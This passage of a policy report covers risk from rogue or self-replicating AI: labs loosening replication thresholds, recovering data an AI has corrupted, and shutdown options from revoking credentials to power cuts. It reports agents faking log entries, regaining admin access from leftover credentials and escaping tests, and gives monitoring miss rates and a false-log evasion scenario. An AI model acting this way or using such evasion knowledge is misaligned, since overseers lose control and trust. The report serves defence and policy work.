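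Air and colleagues trace how autonomous replication stopped triggering safeguards of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed it as a reason to apply ASL-3, a package of stricter protections. The second version, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and the third, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release.

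Both companies still address the wider danger in other ways. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly against misuse by people, and they examined the risk from the models' own misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a threat in its own right. One of its claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic considers it likely that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive.

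Hacking ability remains a tracked category at OpenAI. The category covers the break-in that replication usually requires, but not the skill of installing a copy afterwards. On 7 August, the company decided that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also includes loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a future goal.

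A reasonable argument for dropping the old self-replication threshold is that by 2026 a small open-weight model could copy itself onto an easy target, so the ability no longer distinguished the most dangerous systems. For a closed model, it matters more whether the model would try to take its own weights and whether it could get them past its developer's security. A broad risk assessment can consider both questions.

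However, an outsider can check a threshold more easily than a long argument. A test shows whether a model can replicate under given conditions, and the company must then do what its policy requires. In a broad assessment, the company weighs many uncertain claims and reaches its own conclusion. The two companies also loosened these commitments while models were quickly getting better at replicating, when a fixed threshold would have had the most effect.

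### METR on why the risk was still low

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for METR, an outside group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

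They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review, so the criticism is probably METR's real view. The criticism concerns catastrophes and barely covers the risk that an agent will delete a customer's database.

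If AI systems are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, each more capable model raises the risk unless safeguards improve enough to compensate. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much greater access to Anthropic's data and suggests that this protection was already weakening. METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Such automation could speed up the development of more capable models. Neither review covers Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

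## Recovering data after deletion or silent alteration

When an AI system deletes or changes records, the owner's chance of recovering them depends mostly on copies and logs made beforehand. Deleted records are easier to recover, because any recent intact copy is enough. After a silent alteration, the owner also has to work out when the damage began and find a copy from before then.

### Six steps to a working system

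The most detailed advice comes from CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), a voluntary guide by two international bodies, one made up of central banks and the other of securities regulators. They wrote it for the systems that clear, settle and record financial transactions, but most of it would suit a company with a single database. Recovery goes roughly as follows:

1. Isolate the affected machines.
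2. Establish when the damage began.
3. Find a copy of the data from before that time.
4. Rebuild on clean machines and load the copy there.
5. Replay the legitimate transactions made since the copy.
6. Check the result against records that other parties hold.

Isolating a machine means taking it off the network but leaving it on. Japan's National Police Agency (2026) warns in its report on cyber threats in 2025, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について*, that switching a machine off in a hurry can destroy traces that investigators need.

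Those traces help show when the damage happened. If an agent may have caused it, a log of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions is especially useful, and CPMI-IOSCO recommend keeping one. The agent must not be able to edit this log, because some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in theirs.

The toolkit calls the last uncorrupted state of the data the "golden point". The copy used for recovery may need to include login systems and network settings as well as the data. Maersk almost lost the directory that controlled access to its network. Without such a directory, a company may be unable to open its records even if they are intact.

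Staff should first load a backup in an environment cut off from both the live systems and the internet, because backups can contain an intruder's programs too. One team can test backups there while another looks for the cause.

Replaying transactions brings the old copy up to date. Suppose the clean copy of an account shows 5,000, and the customer then received 1,200 and paid out 400 and 300. The correct balance is

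5,000 + 1,200 − 400 − 300 = 5,500.

If someone had changed the payment of 400 to 40, the damaged ledger would show 5,860. The bank must therefore take the later transactions from the original instructions, not the ledger. CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) tells operators to keep a copy of everything they receive for this purpose. Replaying the instructions would also repeat any false ones sent through a valid account, like those in Bangladesh Bank's name, so the bank still needs the final check against other parties' records.

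If only a few entries are wrong, staff can correct them in the live system instead of restoring an old copy. This is quicker, but the bank then keeps working on machines it doesn't fully trust. That may be acceptable after one mistaken payment, but not after an intruder has had administrator access for months.

### What each kind of copy protects against

| Copy | What it survives | What can still defeat it |
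|---|---|---|
| Live duplicate, updated continuously | Failure of one machine | Deletions and false entries, which it copies at once |
| Separate copy, at another site and under another account | Fire, or misuse of one credential | An intruder who gets both credentials |
| Offline copy, disconnected except during copying | An intruder who controls the whole network | An intruder who waits until someone connects it |
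| Immutable backup, locked until a set date | Deletion by anyone, including administrators | False entries made before the copy, and the end of the lock |

PocketOS kept its backups in the same storage volume as the database, so they were not separate in this sense. A copy in another building would not have been separate either if the agent's token had given access to it.

Offline copies work well against a fast, careless intruder. If a firm connects its backup drive for one hour a day, an attack at a random moment has a one in 24 chance of reaching it. But a patient intruder can wait for the next connection, so a firm should keep several drives and never connect them all at once.

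Immutable backups are the best protection against stolen passwords. In the systems that CPMI-IOSCO describe, the storage software prevents anyone from shortening the lock on a backup. An agent with every credential in the company could not delete a locked backup, though it might bypass the lock by exploiting a flaw in that software. CPMI-IOSCO also warn that locked storage does not by itself guarantee that the data are correct or that anyone can restore them.

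### An alteration found after 45 days

Suppose a firm makes a copy every day and keeps each one for 30 days. An agent changes a supplier's account number on day 0, and somebody notices on day 45. The oldest surviving copy dates from day 15, so every copy contains the false number. To have a clean copy, the firm needs

time to notice the change < time it keeps copies.

Immutability doesn't help here because the lock on the last clean copy expired around day 30, and the later copies preserve the false number.

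Keeping every daily copy for a year would solve the problem at some cost. Keeping one copy from each month for a year is cheaper, since it adds only 12 copies. The newest clean copy could then be up to a month older than the alteration, so the firm might have to replay about 75 days of transactions. Financial firms took about half a year on average to identify a breach, according to IBM's 2020 figures, so even a year of copies may be too short for some intrusions.

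The firm can also try to notice sooner.

### Fingerprints that expose a changed entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, which serves as a fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

A toy version shows how this works. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the amount of the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0. Here is a ledger with three entries, before and after someone changes the first from 400 to 40:

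| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 250 | 43 | 250 | 45 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 | 90 | 17 |

Changing one entry changed all three fingerprints, although the second and third amounts stayed the same. If the intruder leaves the old fingerprints in place, they no longer match the ledger. An intruder with enough access could replace them with 40, 45 and 17, and the ledger would then look consistent. The firm can still detect the change if it has kept the original last fingerprint, 3, where the intruder can't reach it, for example by sending the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening.

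The toy rule has only 97 possible fingerprints, so an intruder could easily find a false ledger that also ends in 3. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

If the firm has saved all the fingerprints elsewhere, the first mismatch shows which entry has changed. It doesn't show when the change happened, but if the firm runs the check every night, the change must have come after the last check that passed. The firm would then notice on day 1 instead of day 45, while it still had clean copies. It would need one of those copies to restore the entry, because nobody can reconstruct an entry from its fingerprint.

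A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true in the first place. If a bookkeeping agent with a valid account records the payment as 40 from the start, the fingerprints calculated from that figure are 40, 45 and 17, and every later check will pass. To find this error, someone has to compare the ledger with the invoice or the other bank's record.

### Sheltered Harbor

American financial institutions have a shared standard for when a bank's main systems and ordinary backups have both failed. The American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* describes the standard as a non-profit scheme under FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats. The standard combines a protected vault for customers' account data with a plan for giving customers access to their money. Institutions that implement both can become certified.

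According to a manual from the backup software company Cohesity, each institution copies its critical account data to a vault every night in a standard format. The vault is encrypted, unchangeable and completely separate from the institution's own systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, presents this kind of vault as a last resort for when normal backup and disaster recovery have failed.

Cohesity, which has a product to sell, says that a bank could offer essential services again within hours, but this is a design goal. A nightly copy would lack the current day's transactions, so a bank that lost everything at five in the afternoon would have to reconstruct that day from other banks' records and customers' instructions. Sheltered Harbor is better suited to recovering from mass deletion than from silent alteration, because the vault would store false balances along with true ones.

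### Backup duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to back up their data, and has applied since 17 January 2025 according to Copla's *DORA Backup Policy*. Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022) reproduces the relevant rule, which requires each firm to document which data it backs up, how often, and how it would restore them. The backup schedule should depend on how critical or confidential the data are.

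Firms must also test their backups and recovery procedures periodically. If a firm restores data on its own systems, those systems must be "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system", according to the legal text in Advisera's *Article 12*. *Cyber storage and DORA*, a blog post by the backup company Keepit, adds that the law requires multiple checks and reconciliations during restoration.

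*DORA038*, an answer from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), acknowledges that the law does not define "source" in the segregation rule. The question was whether the term means the live system or the place where the backups are stored. The distinction matters because an intruder may have got into one and not the other.

The paragraph on backup policies covers the scope and frequency of copies but not how long to keep them. A firm that makes daily copies and deletes each one after 30 days could comply with that paragraph and still have only corrupted copies 45 days after a silent alteration.

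### Restarting in two hours

The best-known recovery deadline is in the 2016 CPMI-IOSCO guidance. Operators of payment systems and similar infrastructure should be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in "extreme but plausible scenarios". They should also use judgement so that restarting does not make matters worse.

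There are good reasons for both parts of that advice. A long stoppage leaves other banks short of money, as in the New York Fed's simulations, but a system that restarts with false balances can send out final payments that nobody can reverse. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Experts question CPMI-Iosco cyber guidance* that industry sources thought meeting the deadline would be difficult and even dangerous.

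The limits are partly physical. At ten gigabits per second, two hours is only enough to move nine terabytes, with no time left for checking. The downtime a firm plans for also has to include

time to restore + time to verify.

If restoring takes 90 minutes and verifying takes six hours, the system is down for seven and a half hours, even though the technicians met their two-hour target for restoring it.

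CPMI-IOSCO largely accepted this point in 2026. The toolkit keeps its aim of recovery within two hours but states that corrupted data may need lengthy reconciliation before a safe restart. It also notes that a system restored within two hours may still have the weakness that let the attacker in.

The toolkit suggests several ways to ease the conflict. An operator can run a second facility on different technology and have banks send their instructions to both, so that corruption in one does not spread to the other. This is expensive, and the added complexity can cause new failures. Operators can also extend their hours, or settle the most urgent payments first and partly by hand. Other institutions may keep a damaged bank disconnected until it can show, perhaps through an independent check, that it has dealt with the cause.

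A review of 37 financial market infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions found that, as of February 2021, a small number lacked plans designed to meet the two-hour recovery aim, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*.

Recovery within two hours seems achievable when a machine has failed, or when an agent has deleted data and a clean, recent copy is ready to run, but not after a silent alteration of unknown age, because just working out when the damage happened could take days.

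### Ukraine's state registers

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack shut down the registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, which cover areas such as property ownership, companies, births and marriages. The ministry manages about 60 databases, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. Ukraine blamed Russia, and there is no suggestion that an AI system was responsible.

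Three days later, a deputy minister predicted full restoration within two weeks, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks, Justice Ministry says* (2024). It took about twice as long. The ministry brought back the registers in stages:

- Notaries could again register wills, inheritance cases and powers of attorney by 30 December, day 11, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024).
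- Online registration of births and marriages resumed on 4 January, day 16, and the companies register on 9 January, day 21, according to Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*. Volokita (2025), in *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register*, reported that the companies register had all its key services back a day later.
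- The ministry announced the return of the remaining critical registers on 20 January, day 32.

Most property sales and long leases had to wait because they required the property register, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*. People did most of the replay step. Notaries did some other work offline and then had five business days to enter it. Enforcement staff were still adding entries from the weeks of downtime when the ministry announced full restoration, according to its statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack*.

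The hackers claimed to have destroyed the data, including backups on servers in Poland, but Ukraine's prime minister said nothing was lost because every register had a backup from before the attack (112.ua, *Shmyhal named the deadlines for the restoration of critical registers*). The justice minister also said the data had survived (Ukrinform, *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*).

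Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, but the government's account fits the outcome much better. A ministry without any backups could hardly have rebuilt so many registers in a month. The claim that no data were lost is harder to judge, since a register can work normally with some entries missing or wrong. The people affected might not find out until they needed those entries, for example to sell a house.

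### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea lost government data without an attack on 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a state data centre in Daejeon. The government first counted 647 systems out of service and later corrected the figure to 709. Two weeks after the fire, fewer than a third were working again, and the last took months to restore.

Most of the interrupted systems could be restored, but G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files, was destroyed. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy at another site. Officials said it was too large to back up. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all their work files there. Formal documents that had gone through the government's electronic approval system survived there, so the main losses were drafts, notes and other working material.

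The amount of data made a backup harder, but probably didn't rule one out. A first copy of 858 terabytes would have taken about eight days over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and after that the government would only have had to copy each day's changes. An ordinary separate copy would have saved the files from the fire, even without a lock or a hash chain.

### How often restoration succeeds

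The best official figures come from Japan, where police survey organisations that report ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt data and demand payment. About 90% of the victims in 2024 had backups, but only about 26% restored their data, according to a Saitama police leaflet on offline backups (2025). In the first half of 2025, about 95% had backups and about 15% restored their data, according to a later Saitama leaflet. In both periods, restoration failed mainly because the attackers had encrypted the backups too.

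The fall from 26% to 15% may be due to chance. Fukuoka police figures from the same national survey for early 2025 show that other questions drew fewer than 50 answers each. If 47 organisations answered this one and seven had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 28%. Even 28% would be low, given that nearly all the organisations had backups.

A larger survey found a better success rate. JIPDEC, a Japanese non-profit, surveyed 1,107 firms in January 2026. Its *ランサムウェア感染被害経験は45%、中小企業もランサムウェア被害の対象に* (2026) reports that 45.8% of them, about 507, had experienced a ransomware infection. Insurance Business' *Japan firms struggle after ransom payments* reports that 222 of the infected firms paid the ransom, and 139 of those still could not recover. Another 141 recovered without paying.

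These figures imply that about 44% of the infected firms recovered, including 37% of those that paid and 49% of those that didn't. Paying may not have lowered a firm's chances of recovery, since firms without usable backups had more reason to pay. The most common consequence, reported by 51.3%, was data lost or damaged beyond repair. The overall recovery rate is higher than in the police survey partly because JIPDEC asked about recovery in general, while the police asked about backups. At least 14 Japanese companies recovered with a decryption tool that the National Police Agency developed, but such a tool wouldn't help if an AI system had deleted the data.

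Ransomware attacks are a better guide than accidental deletions to recovering from an attack by a hostile AI system, because ransomware criminals look for backups and attack them. But ransomware victims know at once that something is wrong, and they can usually trust any copy the attackers didn't reach. Victims of silent alteration wouldn't know right away that their data had changed, or which copies to trust.

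Even successful recoveries are often slow. Just over half of the victims in the police survey for 2025 recovered within a month. In the first half of 2026, restoration took more than a month in over half of cases, according to Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). Only about 18% of the 2025 victims had a plan to keep operating during a cyberattack.

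## Emergency measures against an AI that has already spread

Restoring damaged records does little good while the AI system that damaged them is still running. A developer can halt a model on its own computers, and OpenAI has built a system to do that within 35 seconds. If copies are running elsewhere, responders need help from whoever controls each machine, its network connection or its electricity. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, powerful AI systems cannot be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers.

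### From revoked credentials to a power cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the local measures as a series of steps, ending with the costliest and least precise. The Brown University paper covers only the United States.

| Measure | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
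| Disconnect from the network, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud company | The system has credentials nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchange points | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
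| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

Monitoring misses many attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten trials, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 in some trials, so on average it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks per trial. Axios reports that it caught 50% of malicious behaviour, but this figure seems to count any attack caught at least once.

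Revoking credentials works only if responders know which ones the system holds. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of credentials the product manages, but in July OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in storage.

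Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that responders can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

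Even then, cutting the power could fail because data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Somebody would have to turn off the backup too, probably with the operator's help, but a cooperative operator could simply shut the machines down. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly, and they see the courts as the realistic route if the private firms involved refuse to act.

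Speed matters because a shutdown contains the system only if

time to find it + time to get an order + time to carry it out < time it needs to set up elsewhere.

In Palisade's tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. A court order that took a day would leave time for at least 24 copies in a row, if the system could find enough suitable machines to break into. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

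A power cut leaves the model's weights on the machine's drives, so the copy could start again when the power returns. The cut also destroys any evidence held in memory and stops every other customer's work in the building.

Another proposal, made in 2024 by the think tank Center for a New American Security, is for chips that run only with a valid, regularly checked authorisation. This could stop a copy of the AI without anyone having to find the building it runs in. But it would require agreement among the countries with access to advanced chips, and it would not work on the many chips that companies have already bought without this feature.

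### What responders need to know

A shutdown order has to match the incident. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list four things that officials may need to find out:

- where the incident is coming from
- which measure would stop it with the least disruption
- who controls that measure, and how to reach them
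- how to check that it worked.

Suppose a bank traces false ledger entries to a program on one of its own servers. If the model runs on that server, disconnecting the server stops that copy. If the server holds only connecting software and the model runs on a hijacked machine abroad, disconnecting it protects the bank, but the model can still attack others. Cutting the bank's power would not stop the model either. The last question on the list is hard to answer in both cases, because the false entries may stop while another copy remains inactive in the bank's network.

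People also have to agree that the situation is serious enough to act. Colgan and colleagues list failure to agree quickly as one way a power cut could become necessary, and add that a capable system could deliberately cause such failures by deceiving the people in charge or sending them false monitoring data. Agreeing on the warning signs in advance would help, and the Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale of warning levels for this purpose. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways to contain the system remain.

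Such a scale can be awkward to apply, as OpenAI's July incident shows. The agents did measurable harm and some faked log entries, which would suggest level 4. But the incident began in a test, and OpenAI could still shut the model down. A level 4 alarm might have been useful at Hugging Face, where staff did not know whose agents had broken in, but it might have been excessive anywhere else.

### RAND's three extreme options

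Vermeer, at RAND, looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He chose three options with global reach: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He left out cutting power to data centres and dividing up networks because they are local, though he thinks such measures are probably a critical part of any strategy.

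A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States has an area of about 8 million, so

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 detonations,

which is within his estimate of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

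The option also rests on assumptions that he considers hard to satisfy. The pulses would have to disable the computers that the AI uses, but buildings weaken the pulses. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can find out the real effect without setting off a weapon. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people, who would lose the electricity and communications they need to fight back. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, it might recover first.

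Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating. An American detonation over another country would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and even a partner might respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there, which would do far less damage.

### Shutting down the internet

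The purpose of disconnecting the internet would be to stop a rogue AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has no central switch, and Vermeer found serious obstacles to every approach he considered.

The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is the closest thing the internet has to a centre. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, the top level of the directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 cooperated in a shutdown, saved copies of the directory would keep many connections working for a while. An AI system could also use numerical addresses directly, since names exist mostly for people's convenience.

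Companies exchange internet traffic at more than 1,000 physical exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disconnecting them all would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Persuading or forcing the companies that run the main networks to stop carrying traffic would be similarly difficult, because many of them are outside the United States.

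A partial shutdown could still slow the spread, which may be enough if responders are removing copies at the same time. But it would not remove any copies itself, and the responders would lose internet access too. Banks would lose many of the connections they use to make payments and compare records, which could cause a national financial emergency even if the AI had not altered any financial data. If it had silently altered data, banks would also be cut off from the outside records that could establish the true figures.

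### AI built to fight the rogue AI

Vermeer's third option has two versions. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other would search for the rogue AI's copies and remove them. Both are speculative, and he describes what they would need to do but doesn't offer a design.

A hunter would need to hack well, defeat an adaptable opponent, and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two may be incompatible, because limits that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak to win. A built-in off switch has a similar drawback, since the rogue AI might find and use it. If people lost control of the hunter, they would have two self-spreading systems to remove. The hunter's one clear advantage would be computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have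 to steal its computing power one machine at a time.

Hunters would also enter computers without their owners' consent, as the FBI did to remove PlugX. But the FBI sent a single tested command, and a court would find it much harder to assess a hunter that chose its own actions. Other governments might also treat the hunter's arrival as an attack.

Vermeer judges these tools more likely to be effective than the other two options. He suggests that governments might combine all three, starting with the hunters, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear pulses only as a last resort. But an internet shutdown would hinder the hunters as well as the AI, since hunters that spread over the internet could no longer do so.

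Overall, he concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, which makes prevention more important. He also expects that planning with other countries in advance would create better options than the United States would have alone. This assessment is preliminary. An outbreak on a few hundred rented servers would not require any of the three options.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

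RAND has also examined how officials might make such decisions. Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to agree on advice for the president. Of the roughly 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

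Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

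The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and they conflicted most clearly over China, since a government could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require close and rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

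Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An organisation can usually begin to contain an attack, as Hugging Face did, without knowing who started it, but a government can't safely retaliate until it knows.

Players found several other things missing:

- **Analysis capacity.** The government could not quickly study an unfamiliar AI model or work out where it came from. Much of the necessary talent is in private companies, so players suggested arranging partnerships with AI developers beforehand.
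- **Backup communications and systems.** Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. All four groups wanted backups for critical services such as finance, food and health care.
- **A response plan.** Players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said that the United States had not done the thinking or built the means to carry one out. They did not know which systems to disconnect first, or what harm the disconnections would do.

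Some players thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

An exercise like this can reveal questions officials would struggle to answer and preparations they would wish they had made. It cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether a given response would work, because the designers decided in advance that the AI had spread and what it could do. They also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players' requests for better attribution are unsurprising. The demand for a plan is more persuasive because it came from people with different backgrounds and did not depend on who the attacker was. RAND intends to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place, which would be a better test of whether they help.

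### Who could order a shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which was meant for other purposes, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it. The order worked because Anthropic was running the models itself.

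A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency slowdown or shutdown after consulting commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. At the end of November the bill was still in committee.

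The bill would not cover much of what has gone wrong so far. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that operators offer to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Small open-weight models, the kind that have copied themselves in tests, would probably fall below the thresholds.

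The bill is very broad in another respect. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. An agent that deleted a customer's database by mistake and then stopped when told might meet this definition, though not Vermeer's.

Critics object to the very idea of an AI kill switch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) defends the claim in its title. One reasonable concern is that an intruder who took control of a shutdown system could use it to switch off services that hospitals or banks rely on. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when it would be justified.

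California's governor issued an executive order in September to advance the creation of a kill switch. The British government rejected calls for one that month, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. As the remark in Hale's title suggests, a national switch would not stop a system built and run in another country.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, a power the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had left their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, a gap much like the one in the American bill. Taking a model off the market also does not delete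 a copy that has escaped.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives officials even less authority in an emergency. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, so a company that ignored a request to shut down a model would not be breaking the law.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Officials can act only on incidents they know about. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027.

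| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days if a model's weights get out |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | 15 days |

In an August opinion article, Congressman Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, also described a proposal for federal reporting within seven days and notice to Congress within 48 hours for the most serious incidents.

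Most of these deadlines are too slow for containment if each copy of the AI can set up another within an hour. They also generally run from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic did not notice its earliest incidents for about three months, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report before then. Reports are more useful for warning other companies and revealing patterns than for stopping an AI that is already spreading.

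California's law may not require a report when an AI damages only records. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm to property mainly when the harm exceeds a billion dollars. If a rogue agent corrupted one small bank's ledger, the incident might meet neither test, although the bank might still have to report the attack under financial or data-protection rules.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws where they protect people more than the federal law would.

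### Servers abroad and servers with no known owner

An American court can authorise officials to remove a program from computers in the United States, but its order does not bind a hosting company in another country. Responders would have to rely on that country's authorities, as the security company Sekoia did with the PlugX malware, and those authorities might not act.

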